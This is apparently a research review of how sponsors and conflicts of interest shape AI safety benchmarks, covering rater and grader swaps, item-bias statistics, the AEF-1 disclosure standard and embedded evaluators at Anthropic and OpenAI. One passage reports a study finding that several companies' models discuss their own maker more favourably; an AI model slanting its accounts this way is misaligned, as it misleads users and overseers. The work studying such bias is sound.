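Relabelling means giving the same items to a different group of raters and comparing their labels with the official ones. DICES allows this for 350 of its conversations, which in-house experts had labelled as safe or unsafe. These experts write the guidelines for other raters and oversee safety evaluations, so their labels are close to an official company view. After removing careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues had labels for every conversation from 104 people in the United States.

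The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed about 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4 per cent the reverse. Replacing the experts with the crowd would therefore have lowered the share of conversations rated unsafe by 26 percentage points. The experts were stricter than the crowd, although some readers might expect a company's experts to be too lenient. But a majority vote hides disagreement within the crowd, because a conversation that 45 of the 104 people found unsafe still counts as safe. The researchers had also chosen conversations in which people were trying to provoke the chatbot, so disagreement about ordinary conversations may be lower.

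*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite pattern in images for one kind of harm. The researchers recruited 637 people in 30 groups of similar size, defined by age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 1,000 images together with the prompts that produced them. Raters trained in safety policy had already judged the same images and called 24 per cent of them unsafe. These raters often missed biased images, such as those based on stereotypes, that the new raters considered unsafe, but they missed fewer sexually explicit or violent ones. Nobody had recorded the policy raters' demographics, so the study can't show whether their training or their backgrounds explain the difference. The researchers also favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed, which makes disagreement look more common than it is.

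Differences between groups in that study were real but modest. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Raters in the same group also disagreed a great deal, so a new panel can give different verdicts just because it has different individuals in it. An investigator needs many raters per item to distinguish this effect from a difference in values.

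Safety ratings can depend on where raters come from as well as on their demographics. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets that reported both. In six of these, a rater's cultural region helped to predict the ratings even after controlling for the available demographics. About 10 per cent of items were likely to pass as safe unless the panel included people from the culture that objected to them. Even that small share could easily decide a close ranking or push a model over a pass mark.

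In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, raters disagreed about whether an answer was harmful in 143 of 525 cases, or 27 per cent. Each rater gave the highest severity scores to categories close to his or her own experience of disability. Yet when they judged the prompts, the raters ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order. Replacing one rater with another could therefore change how many answers pass without changing which harms look worst.

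Benchmark makers differ on how to handle disagreement among raters. Some of the developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) saw it as a fault they had to remove before a benchmark could be valid. Others thought it reflected real differences in what people find unsafe, and one wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of views. The first approach can hide a sponsor's norm. If a company trains its raters until they all apply its guidelines the same way, the labels will look very reliable but won't show that the raters once disagreed.

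An investigator would need three sets of labels to connect a difference to the sponsor. Suppose the sponsor's raters call 30 per cent of answers unsafe, new raters using the sponsor's guidelines call 28 per cent unsafe, and new raters without guidelines call 18 per cent unsafe. The guidelines then account for 10 points of the 12-point difference between the first and last groups, and the choice of raters accounts for the other 2. This wouldn't show which labels are right, because the raters without guidelines may have missed dangers that the guidelines describe.

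### Changing the grader

The same idea works for AI graders and is much cheaper. The investigator keeps the answers fixed, changes the grading model or its instructions, and recalculates the scores. This can reveal both self-preference and norms in the wording of the instructions.

Zhang wrote 12 versions of the grading instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 apply each version to six models' answers to HarmBench. DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 points. The wording also changed how some pairs of models ranked. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Sonnet with one version (7.9 per cent against 5.8) but a lower rate with another (15.0 against 16.8). The wording hardly changed the rate for harassment, but it changed the rate for copyright by up to 39.6 points.

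Investigators can check a sponsored test by writing 11 other reasonable versions of the official instructions and comparing where the sponsor's model places under each. If the model places higher under the official version than under any other, that is mildly suspicious, because a version chosen at random would come out on top about 1 time in 12.

A test for a sponsor's norm should change one thing at a time. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 versions among three grading models. GLM-5 was probably a more lenient grader than Sonnet, even though it called 14.2 per cent of answers harmful, compared with 7.9 per cent for Sonnet. GLM-5 had received only the third wording of each type, which was also the strictest wording when Sonnet used it. With those same four versions, Sonnet called an average of about 17 per cent of answers harmful. Zhang acknowledges that this experiment doesn't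 cleanly separate the effect of the grading model from the effect of the wording, and that neither experiment shows which instructions are right.

Changing the grader sometimes changes the scores but barely changes the ranking. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of how models treat countries in political conflicts, GLM-4.7 as grader gave bias scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did, but the two ranked the models in nearly the same order (a correlation of 0.93). A buyer who only wants to compare models could ignore the difference, but if a regulator set a fixed pass mark, the choice of grader could decide whether a model passes.

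Graders also agree more on some questions than on others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that in one category of harm, AI graders mostly agreed on whether an answer was a refusal but agreed least on whether it was safe. They agreed much more on violence. If an investigator changes the grader only for questions about violence, the test may look more robust than it is.

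### Mirrored items

Some norms treat two sides differently, and an investigator can look for these by swapping the sides. For example, if a question describes country A's navy boarding a fishing boat from country B, the investigator writes a second version with the countries reversed and checks whether the grader marks equivalent answers the same way. Political parties, religions and companies can also be swapped. CAISI's narrative test had no such pairs of questions.

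A related check is to hide the names from the grader. When *Poli-Bias* hid the countries' identities from Claude, Claude's scores agreed with its original ones at 0.97, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. When Claude graded the same named material twice, the agreement was 0.99, so the countries' names had little effect on its scores.

Tests that vary the company being discussed come closer to the question of sponsors. In the preregistered study *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and scored how favourably each model discussed them. They found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker more favourably than other companies, but found no good evidence of this for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

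Comparing a company's model with other companies' models helps separate favouritism from differences between the stories. Suppose the company's model scores 0.60 for favourable treatment of its maker's scandals and 0.50 for other companies' scandals, while the other models score 0.54 and 0.50 on the same two sets of stories. The maker's scandals may be milder, which would explain 0.04 of the difference, and the remaining 0.06 suggests that the model favours its maker. Finke and Casper put the largest effect, xAI's, at 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1.

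This study tested models, not a sponsor's influence on a benchmark, but someone could apply the same design to graders or whole tests by replacing the news stories with the sponsor's products. The method works only when the two sides are comparable. If a question asks whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, swapping China for Sweden changes the correct answer. Many norms also have no opposite to swap in. A rule that advice needs a disclaimer applies equally to every company and country, so mirrored items would not reveal it.

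### Items that suit one group of models

People who study exams have long looked for questions that are unfair to one group. Suppose boys and girls of the same ability do equally well on most of a mathematics exam, but girls do much worse on one question that assumes knowledge of football. That question shows differential item functioning, meaning it is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

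Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for such items in five benchmarks, using five families of models: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. They added a term to the kind of formula CAISI uses, so that the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*η* + *b* + *d*)))

Here *η* reflects the model's abilities, *b* is how easy the item is, and *d* is any advantage or disadvantage the model's family has on that item. If *η* + *b* is zero, a model from a family with *d* = 0.5 succeeds 62 per cent of the time and one from a family with *d* = −0.5 succeeds 38 per cent of the time, although the two models are equally able.

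The researchers kept the half of the items with the smallest differences between families. They adjusted the weights to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty, so if 20 of 40 items in a subject remained, each counted double. To avoid choosing items to suit particular models, they selected the items using models from half of the owners and scored the models from the other half. Then they counted how many pairs of models from different families changed places, among pairs that had originally scored within one percentage point of each other. They compared the results with those from random halves of the same benchmarks.

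| Benchmark | Close pairs that changed places | With a typical random half |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

In four of the five benchmarks, items that suit certain model families often determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher. They matter far less otherwise, since only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of all comparisons between families changed. No family gained on every benchmark. Zheng and Yang also had two language models label the content of the items, but no subject or type of question clearly explained the pattern. The method can find items for a person to inspect but may not show what is unusual about them.

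To look for a sponsor's influence, an investigator would separate the sponsor's models from all others and check whether the items the sponsor paid for tend to suit its own models. But a typical AI company has released perhaps a few dozen models, far fewer than the 1,823 or more whose answers Zheng and Yang had for each benchmark. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a method that doesn't require fixing the groups in advance. It places models and items on a shared map, where a model does worse than expected on items far from it. An investigator could check whether the sponsor's items cluster around its models.

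Such items are also common where no sponsor is involved. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used languages as the groups and found that an average of 48.3 per cent of items in the mathematics test MGSM, and 31.8 per cent in the general-knowledge test MMLU, were unusually hard or easy in another language compared with English. Finding many such items in a sponsored test would therefore be weak evidence of a sponsor's norm unless similar unsponsored tests had fewer.

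This method cannot detect an advantage that runs through the whole test. The formula estimates ability from the test's own items, so if every question suits the sponsor's models equally well, those models look more able.

### Before and after a change of sponsor

Investigators can also compare an institute's work before and after a change of sponsor or of the sponsor's instructions. The renaming of the British institute, for example, gives a date on which to divide its work. But investigators also need to estimate what would have happened without the change. Suppose the share of an institute's reports that dealt with bias fell from 30 to 10 per cent after a change of sponsor, while at a similar institute that kept the same sponsor it fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Attention to bias was declining somewhat across the field, so the change of sponsor would explain at most about 15 of the 20 points.

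This comparison depends on finding a similar institute, which is hard in so small a field. Other things often change at the same time as the sponsor, as they did between the readings of the dioxin slides. The order of events can also mislead, because an evaluator may change its work to attract a new sponsor before any money arrives. If the old and new sponsors want the same things, the comparison will show no difference.

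### How many benchmarks a comparison would need

Someone could also copy medicine's approach and compare sponsored benchmarks with others. If a company's model ranked first on 9 of 20 benchmarks that the company sponsored and on 6 of 20 that it didn't, the difference would look suspicious.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if sponsorship made no difference. There are 15 first places among the 40 benchmarks. The probability that exactly *k* of them fall in the sponsored group is

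C(20, *k*) × C(20, 15 − *k*) / C(40, 15)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Only the splits 8–7 and 7–8 are more even than 9–6, and each has a probability of 0.243. The answer is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.243, or about 0.51. Even without any favouring, a gap this large would turn up about half the time.

That wouldn't clear the company either, because 20 benchmarks in each group are too few. If the true rates were 45 and 30 per cent, a study of this size would miss the difference more than four times in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent level, each group would need about

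(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 0.15² ≈ 160

benchmarks. A smaller effect needs many more. If sponsorship raised the rate of first places by the same ratio as in Cochrane's figure for effectiveness, from 30 to about 38 per cent, each group would need more than 500.

Real benchmarks would make detection harder because they overlap. MMLU-Pro, for instance, builds on MMLU, so the two aren't fully separate evidence. Tests of the same thing can also disagree when no sponsor is involved. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked a set of models with several widely used methods for measuring bias and got different rankings. A sponsor's effect would have to be distinguishable from this variation.

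A small study can occasionally detect a large effect, but its estimate of the size will be imprecise. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* compared reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 not sponsored by industry. The risk ratio is 17, but the confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 127. The comparison group included reviews that didn't disclose their funding. Without them, the ratio falls to 7.5, with an interval from just above 1 to 52. AI researchers would also have to choose whether to count benchmarks with no declared sponsor as unsponsored.

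Researchers could use fewer benchmarks if they compared scores instead of counting first places. They could predict each model's score on a benchmark from its results on other benchmarks, then measure how far the actual score differs from the prediction. If this difference typically varies by 5 points between benchmarks, about 44 benchmarks in each group would be enough to detect an average advantage of 3 points. Pooling benchmarks sponsored by several companies would also help, since no single company is likely to have sponsored 160.

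No one appears to have published such a study for AI benchmarks. The closest work, by Finke and Casper, compares how models treat their makers. The funding map from the 2026 machine-learning conference could help researchers draw the two samples, although it relies on disclosed ties. Until someone does such a study, AI has no equivalent of medicine's risk ratio of 1.27, and individual cases such as FrontierMath can't supply one.

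### Norms that every sponsor shares

All these comparisons look for a difference, so none can find a norm that is the same on both sides. Suppose two sponsored tests give the same model the scores

*S*<sub>1</sub> = *T* + *c* + *a*

*S*<sub>2</sub> = *T* + *c* + *b*

where *T* is the score it deserves, *c* is the effect of a norm both sponsors share, and *a* and *b* are the effects of their separate norms. Subtracting one score from the other leaves *a* − *b*. The shared part disappears, however large it is, and adding more benchmarks won't bring it back.

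Rastogi and colleagues compared the policy raters' verdicts with those of two automated classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. All three judged the same 307 of the 450 images in the bias category to be safe. Anyone who replaced one of them with another would have seen no change in these verdicts and concluded that they were reliable. The more diverse panel showed that all three often missed biased images.

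AI graders may be especially prone to this because they tend to agree with one another. When judging how harmful stereotypes are, the 23 AI graders in *StereoTales* (2026) were more consistent with each other than human raters were. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), nine language models agreed closely when they scored political positions. The paper treats this agreement only as a check that the method is coherent, and says that confirmation has to come from raters who don't share its frame. Simulating random mistakes doesn't solve the problem either. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) changed graders' labels at random 1,000 times and the rankings barely moved, but the paper notes that this can't rule out a bias that pushes every label the same way.

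Someone who doesn't hold a shared norm can reveal it by examining the test, which is how the international AI standards committee's definition of risk was noticed. Investigators can look for such people by asking patients, job applicants or speakers of less common languages to judge the same items. But they are unlikely to think of asking people whose objections have never occurred to them.

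## Does disclosure expose the sponsor's influence?

Outsiders would have less to work out if evaluators disclosed the relevant facts. Evaluators can disclose interests, such as who paid for a test, who owns shares in the companies concerned and where the testers used to work. They can also disclose choices, such as what they counted as harm, which grader they used, where they set the pass mark and why.

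Suppose a health insurer pays for a test of chatbots that tell patients whether they need a doctor. Of 1,000 cases, 100 are urgent. Chatbot A misses 10 urgent cases and sends 300 other patients to a doctor needlessly. Chatbot B misses 20 and sends 90. If a missed case counts as 10 times as bad as a needless visit, A gets 400 penalty points and B gets 290, so B wins. If the evaluator disclosed only who funded the test, readers would know that the sponsor pays for needless visits and so might like the result, but not that the result depended on the weight of 10. If the evaluator disclosed only the weight, readers could calculate that A wins whenever a missed case is more than 21 times as bad as a needless visit, but they wouldn't know that the sponsor had a financial reason to prefer a low weight.

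Readers can spot a norm built into an evaluation more easily from its disclosed design choices than from a statement of interests, and they can then reweight the result no matter who paid for it. Disclosing the sponsor's interests is more useful for revealing possible favouritism, as when readers learned that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and held most of the solutions.

### What AEF-1 requires

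AEF-1 is the closest thing third-party evaluators have to shared disclosure rules. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including Transluce, METR, RAND and SecureBio, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. METR staff contributed to the standard. Evaluators therefore had a large part in writing the rules about their own conflicts of interest. They understand the practical problems, but they also have a reason to avoid rules they would struggle to meet.

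Section 2.2 bars the system provider (the company whose system is being tested) from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. That would exclude a company's own subsidiary. But an ordinary fee isn't obviously "control", and evaluators disagree about fees. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, whereas Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair compensation. Section 2.2 also applies only to the provider, so a foundation could supply nine tenths of an evaluator's budget and choose its director without breaching it.

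Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Its third item covers shareholdings, and its fifth covers people on the evaluation who also work for the provider or one of its direct competitors. AEF-1 turns these items into questions on a checklist, which METR has published with its reports.

AEF-1 also requires evaluators to have autonomy over an evaluation's scope, methods and presentation of results, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). But as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators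 it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text. Anthropic's separate rule for new evaluators gives them a reason to make their first report agreeable to the company, and AEF-1's checklist of shareholdings and jobs wouldn't reveal that incentive.

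AEF-1 does not require evaluators to justify their value judgements. Adan and colleagues summarise it as a test of whether an evaluation had adequate access and resources, analytic autonomy and a transparent method. An evaluator could meet all of these conditions while using AILuminate's rule that professional advice needs a disclaimer but needn't be correct, as long as it chose the rule freely and described it openly. AEF-1 usefully protects evaluators' norms from interference by the company under test, but readers still have to judge for themselves whether those norms are good.

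### METR's "reasonable person" test

METR's own conflict-of-interest policy is broader than the checklist. Staff must first write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the result materially less, which is the test Bak-Coleman borrowed for his map. METR commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain.

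This test can catch ties that nobody thought to list, such as a close friendship or an informal job offer. Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the reasonable person. If moral seduction works as Moore and colleagues describe, staff who have come to see a tie as harmless will tend to imagine an outsider who agrees with them. METR could reduce this problem with little effort by showing the written details, with names removed, to a few actual outsiders and asking how much their trust had changed.

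The test also works only for ties that someone can describe as a conflict. If everyone on a team and their donors believe that loss of control is the most important risk from AI, the team has nothing to disclose.

### The assessment of Anthropic

METR applied these rules in an unusually sensitive case in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic let it study internal data for about 11 weeks and interview employees so it could find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

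One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to METR disclosures cited in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Bak-Coleman points out that METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct because the evaluator didn't have the job yet. Readers learned about the talks only because METR disclosed more than the question required.

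The job talks could have pushed METR's findings in either direction, or not affected them at all. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. It also said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic can't have welcomed these criticisms, and an evaluator who wanted to please a future employer would probably have left them out. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and some investors would be glad to hear that its research had doubled in speed.

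Disclosure of the evidence was much more limited. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that METR had "complete independence" in reaching its conclusions, but accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers to speed up too.

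That is a serious reason, especially for anyone who shares METR's worries about the pace of AI research. Still, readers could learn about one evaluator's job prospects but not see most of the best evidence for the conclusion. Readers who suspected bias could not check whether it had affected the conclusion.

### What the checklist misses

In his critique of AEF-1, published on 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman says that no specific question on the standard's checklist would catch any of the conflicts of interest in a case he invented. In this case, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluator. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During an evaluation of the company, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. He also worries that he would lose future access if his report were critical.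 He writes a favourable report and takes the job.

The best-documented gap concerns past employment. A person who left a company last month, or finished consulting for it, can truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous work. Bak-Coleman gives two examples besides the job talks. A former OpenAI employee worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others, and the report's checklist doesn't mention his recent job. A former OpenAI consultant, who also contributed to the GPT-4o system card, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Neither example shows bias, and people who leave a company can be hostile to it as easily as loyal, but readers would still want to know about these ties.

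Medical and scientific journals routinely ask authors about past interests. PNAS treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, and the disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors covers the previous 36 months. In July 2025, before AEF-1 appeared, Koivula and Tlaie warned in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that assessors might later take jobs at companies they had evaluated, and compared them to regulators who join the firms they used to oversee. It would be easy to add a disclosure question about the past three years and any current job talks.

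Competitors' stakes in assessors raise a harder problem. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of four outside assessors of its internal models. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns its stake, section 2.4 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Section 2.2 wouldn't bar the arrangement, because Anthropic isn't the provider of the system under test. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

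Goodfire could also have conflicting incentives. A shareholder that competes with OpenAI might welcome a harsh assessment. But Goodfire will use its software to help OpenAI monitor training, fix unwanted behaviour and improve its models, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI and to report that the software works. Readers who learned of both ties couldn't assume they cancel out, because they wouldn't know how strong each one was.

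Some medical bodies go beyond disclosure. Under the joint rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, a tie to the maker of a competing drug or device counts as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An AI evaluator could copy this by letting a conflicted specialist explain the evidence while others word the conclusion. This would often be more practical than excluding the specialist in such a small field.

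A rule about disclosing family ties needs a limit. A question about the shares and jobs of close relatives would cover the sister in Bak-Coleman's story without requiring evaluators to investigate distant relatives. Donors' holdings are more difficult, because an evaluator may not know what its donors own. But it could ask its largest donors whether they have significant stakes in the companies it assesses, and publish the answers. Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as resources that the evaluator controls, since the donor can't withdraw them at will during the funded period, but this reasoning no longer holds when the evaluator needs the grant renewed.

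Better disclosure questions would reveal little about the pressure to preserve future access. Almost every evaluator of unreleased models depends on that access, so an honest disclosure would be nearly the same in every report. METR's *Featured Research* labels each report either "Partnership" or "No company involvement", so readers can at least see when the pressure exists. Comparing the two groups for signs of leniency would be hard, because the reports without company involvement include those on DeepSeek and Qwen, and any difference might come from the models.

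The AI Evaluator Forum doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the critique. It could fairly say that AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, and that the general wording of section 2.4 already covers a relevant job offer even though the checklist doesn't ask about one. Its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, also describes AEF-1 as an early example and calls for "far more work". But a general duty depends much more than a specific question does on the evaluator recognising the conflict, and a conflict can distort that judgement.

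### How people respond to a disclosed conflict

More complete disclosure would help only if people responded to it sensibly. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Some participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, who had a better view, advised them. The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimators' accuracy too, but paid others more when the estimators guessed too high. Only some estimators knew about this conflict of interest.

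Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about it and about $24 when they did. The estimators who knew discounted the advice more, but not by the full extra $4, so they did worse than those who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

The same three researchers looked for reasons in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Some advisers exaggerated because they expected the listener to discount what they said. Disclosure also made biased advice seem more acceptable to advisers, as if a warning had made the listener responsible for the outcome. Estimators did better when they could compare a conflicted adviser directly with another one. This suggests publishing a sponsored evaluation beside an unsponsored one of the same model, rather than relying on a disclosure note at the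 end.

Estimating coins in a one-off game is very different from evaluating AI. METR has a reputation to protect, and other experts read its reports. Advisers who set out to exaggerate also differ from the sincere but biased auditors Moore and colleagues describe. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI evaluators become less careful after they disclose a conflict. The listeners' difficulty in judging how much to discount the advice transfers best, since people reading an AI evaluation have even less idea how much to discount it.

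Later studies of medical readers point to the same difficulty. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial as when the US National Institutes of Health had, and they marked down rigorous and weak trials alike. John and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, gave the authors' disclosures to a random subset of reviewers at a medical journal. The disclosures had no detectable effect on how the reviewers rated the papers.

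Experts find it hard to correct for a disclosed conflict of interest because the disclosure doesn't show which evaluators were biased by it. Suppose ten evaluators disclose job talks with the company whose model they are assessing. One raises the model's score by 20 points to please the company, and the other nine change nothing. A reader who knows the average effect will subtract 2 points from every score, which is 18 too few for the biased evaluator and 2 too many for each of the others. A second team could identify the biased score by regrading the same answers, provided that the evaluators had published those answers and their grading rules.

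Mother Jones's highly critical article on OpenAI's assessors ends by disclosing that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Readers can't tell whether the lawsuit affected the tone, but they don't need to, because they can check the article's claims about the assessors' terms against the published announcements.

Requiring disclosure can still improve behaviour before anyone reads the disclosure. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid it when they would have to disclose it. This may be the best argument for tightening AEF-1's questions. If an evaluator had to report talks about a job, it would have a reason to take the person involved off the project. At present, it can keep that person on the project and truthfully answer "No".

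### Documenting the choices

Governments are beginning to publish guidance on disclosing choices. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation, says that evaluators should explain why they developed an evaluation, which risks or opportunities it concerns and where its results apply. Readers can then judge whether the design, metrics and data suit that purpose. ISED's guidance and NIST's outline come closer than AEF-1 to calling for reasons, but ISED's guidance leaves the purpose itself largely unquestioned. The insurer in the earlier example could state that it wanted to reduce needless visits, and a weight of 10 would suit that purpose well.

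Benchmark makers have had detailed schemes for longer. *BetterBench*, published by Anka Reuel and colleagues at Stanford in 2024, assessed 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices, from design to maintenance. A benchmark gained marks, for example, for defining the concept it tested and explaining its choice of metric. The researchers found that 17 of the 24 provided no easy way to reproduce their results, and that 14 didn't repeat their tests or report whether differences were statistically significant. A later, larger review by Bean and colleagues found that the problem had persisted, and that only about 16 per cent of benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models.

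These schemes mostly reward makers for describing their choices clearly rather than for choosing well. A benchmark with AILuminate's equal weights could get the top score for documentation. Documenting the weights would still be progress, because critics need to see them to object to them.

Other audits have found faults that documentation alone would have missed, because the test's makers didn't know about them. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests whether AI agents can handle customer service requests. They ran an agent that did nothing, and it got 38 per cent of the airline tasks right. Some requests were impossible to fulfil, so the scoring program counted leaving the airline's records unchanged as correct. That rule looks sensible on paper, but it gives an agent that does nothing the same credit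 as one that considers the request and refuses it.

Evaluators should also disclose who made each choice. Adan and colleagues distinguish "framework authority", the power to decide what counts as harm and how to score it, from "content authority", the power to contribute tasks, data or languages within that framework. In a joint government test of AI agents in 2025, Kenyan researchers built tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. The report rightly credits the Kenyan staff as co-authors, but a reader who sees several countries on the title page could easily assume that all of them decided what counted as a safe answer.

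The timing of a choice also matters. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes assessments in which the team fixes its clinical scenarios, expected responses and scoring criteria before it looks at a system's answers. The applicant can correct factual errors but has no control over the ratings. Fixing the criteria first stops anyone from moving a pass mark after seeing that the sponsor's product narrowly missed it. A sponsor could still argue for a convenient pass mark at the start, so the evaluator would also have to publish the reasons for choosing that mark.

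Evaluators can only explain choices they know they made. The people who drafted the international standard on AI management could have truthfully answered every question about their employers and shareholdings without mentioning the definition of risk they all shared. A form with a fixed list of decisions would help more if evaluators had to give at least one rejected alternative for each decision and the results under both options. A drafter who had to name another definition of risk would probably have thought of the people the system might harm.

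## Can plural evaluators, outside review and other ways of paying correct it?

A form can require evaluators to name the alternatives they rejected, but the same people still make the choices. Other remedies would change who evaluates, who checks the evaluation or who pays for it. In autumn 2026, AI companies began the most ambitious trial of such remedies so far by letting outside evaluators work in their offices.

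### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. As a first step, he wanted each leading company to give a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of its own staff (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to make this access permanent. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would follow.

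Evaluators had good reasons to want this. Until recently they often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also cause harm while only its developer is using it, and the risk depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it stood to gain, but the incident supports its argument.

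Amodei says that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. This mostly checks the company against its own promises. If a company has promised to test whether its models help with biological weapons, but not whether they give bad medical advice, an evaluator could do this job perfectly and never mention medicine. Amodei also wants evaluators to report incidents and help assess whether models are aligned, which would let them look beyond those promises.

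Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more open of the two companies' arrangements so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

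Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a regulator picks a bank's examiners, who apply the state's rules, whereas Anthropic picked METR. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money. But six people who work beside Anthropic's staff for months may come to see risks as the staff do, which would be moral seduction without payment.

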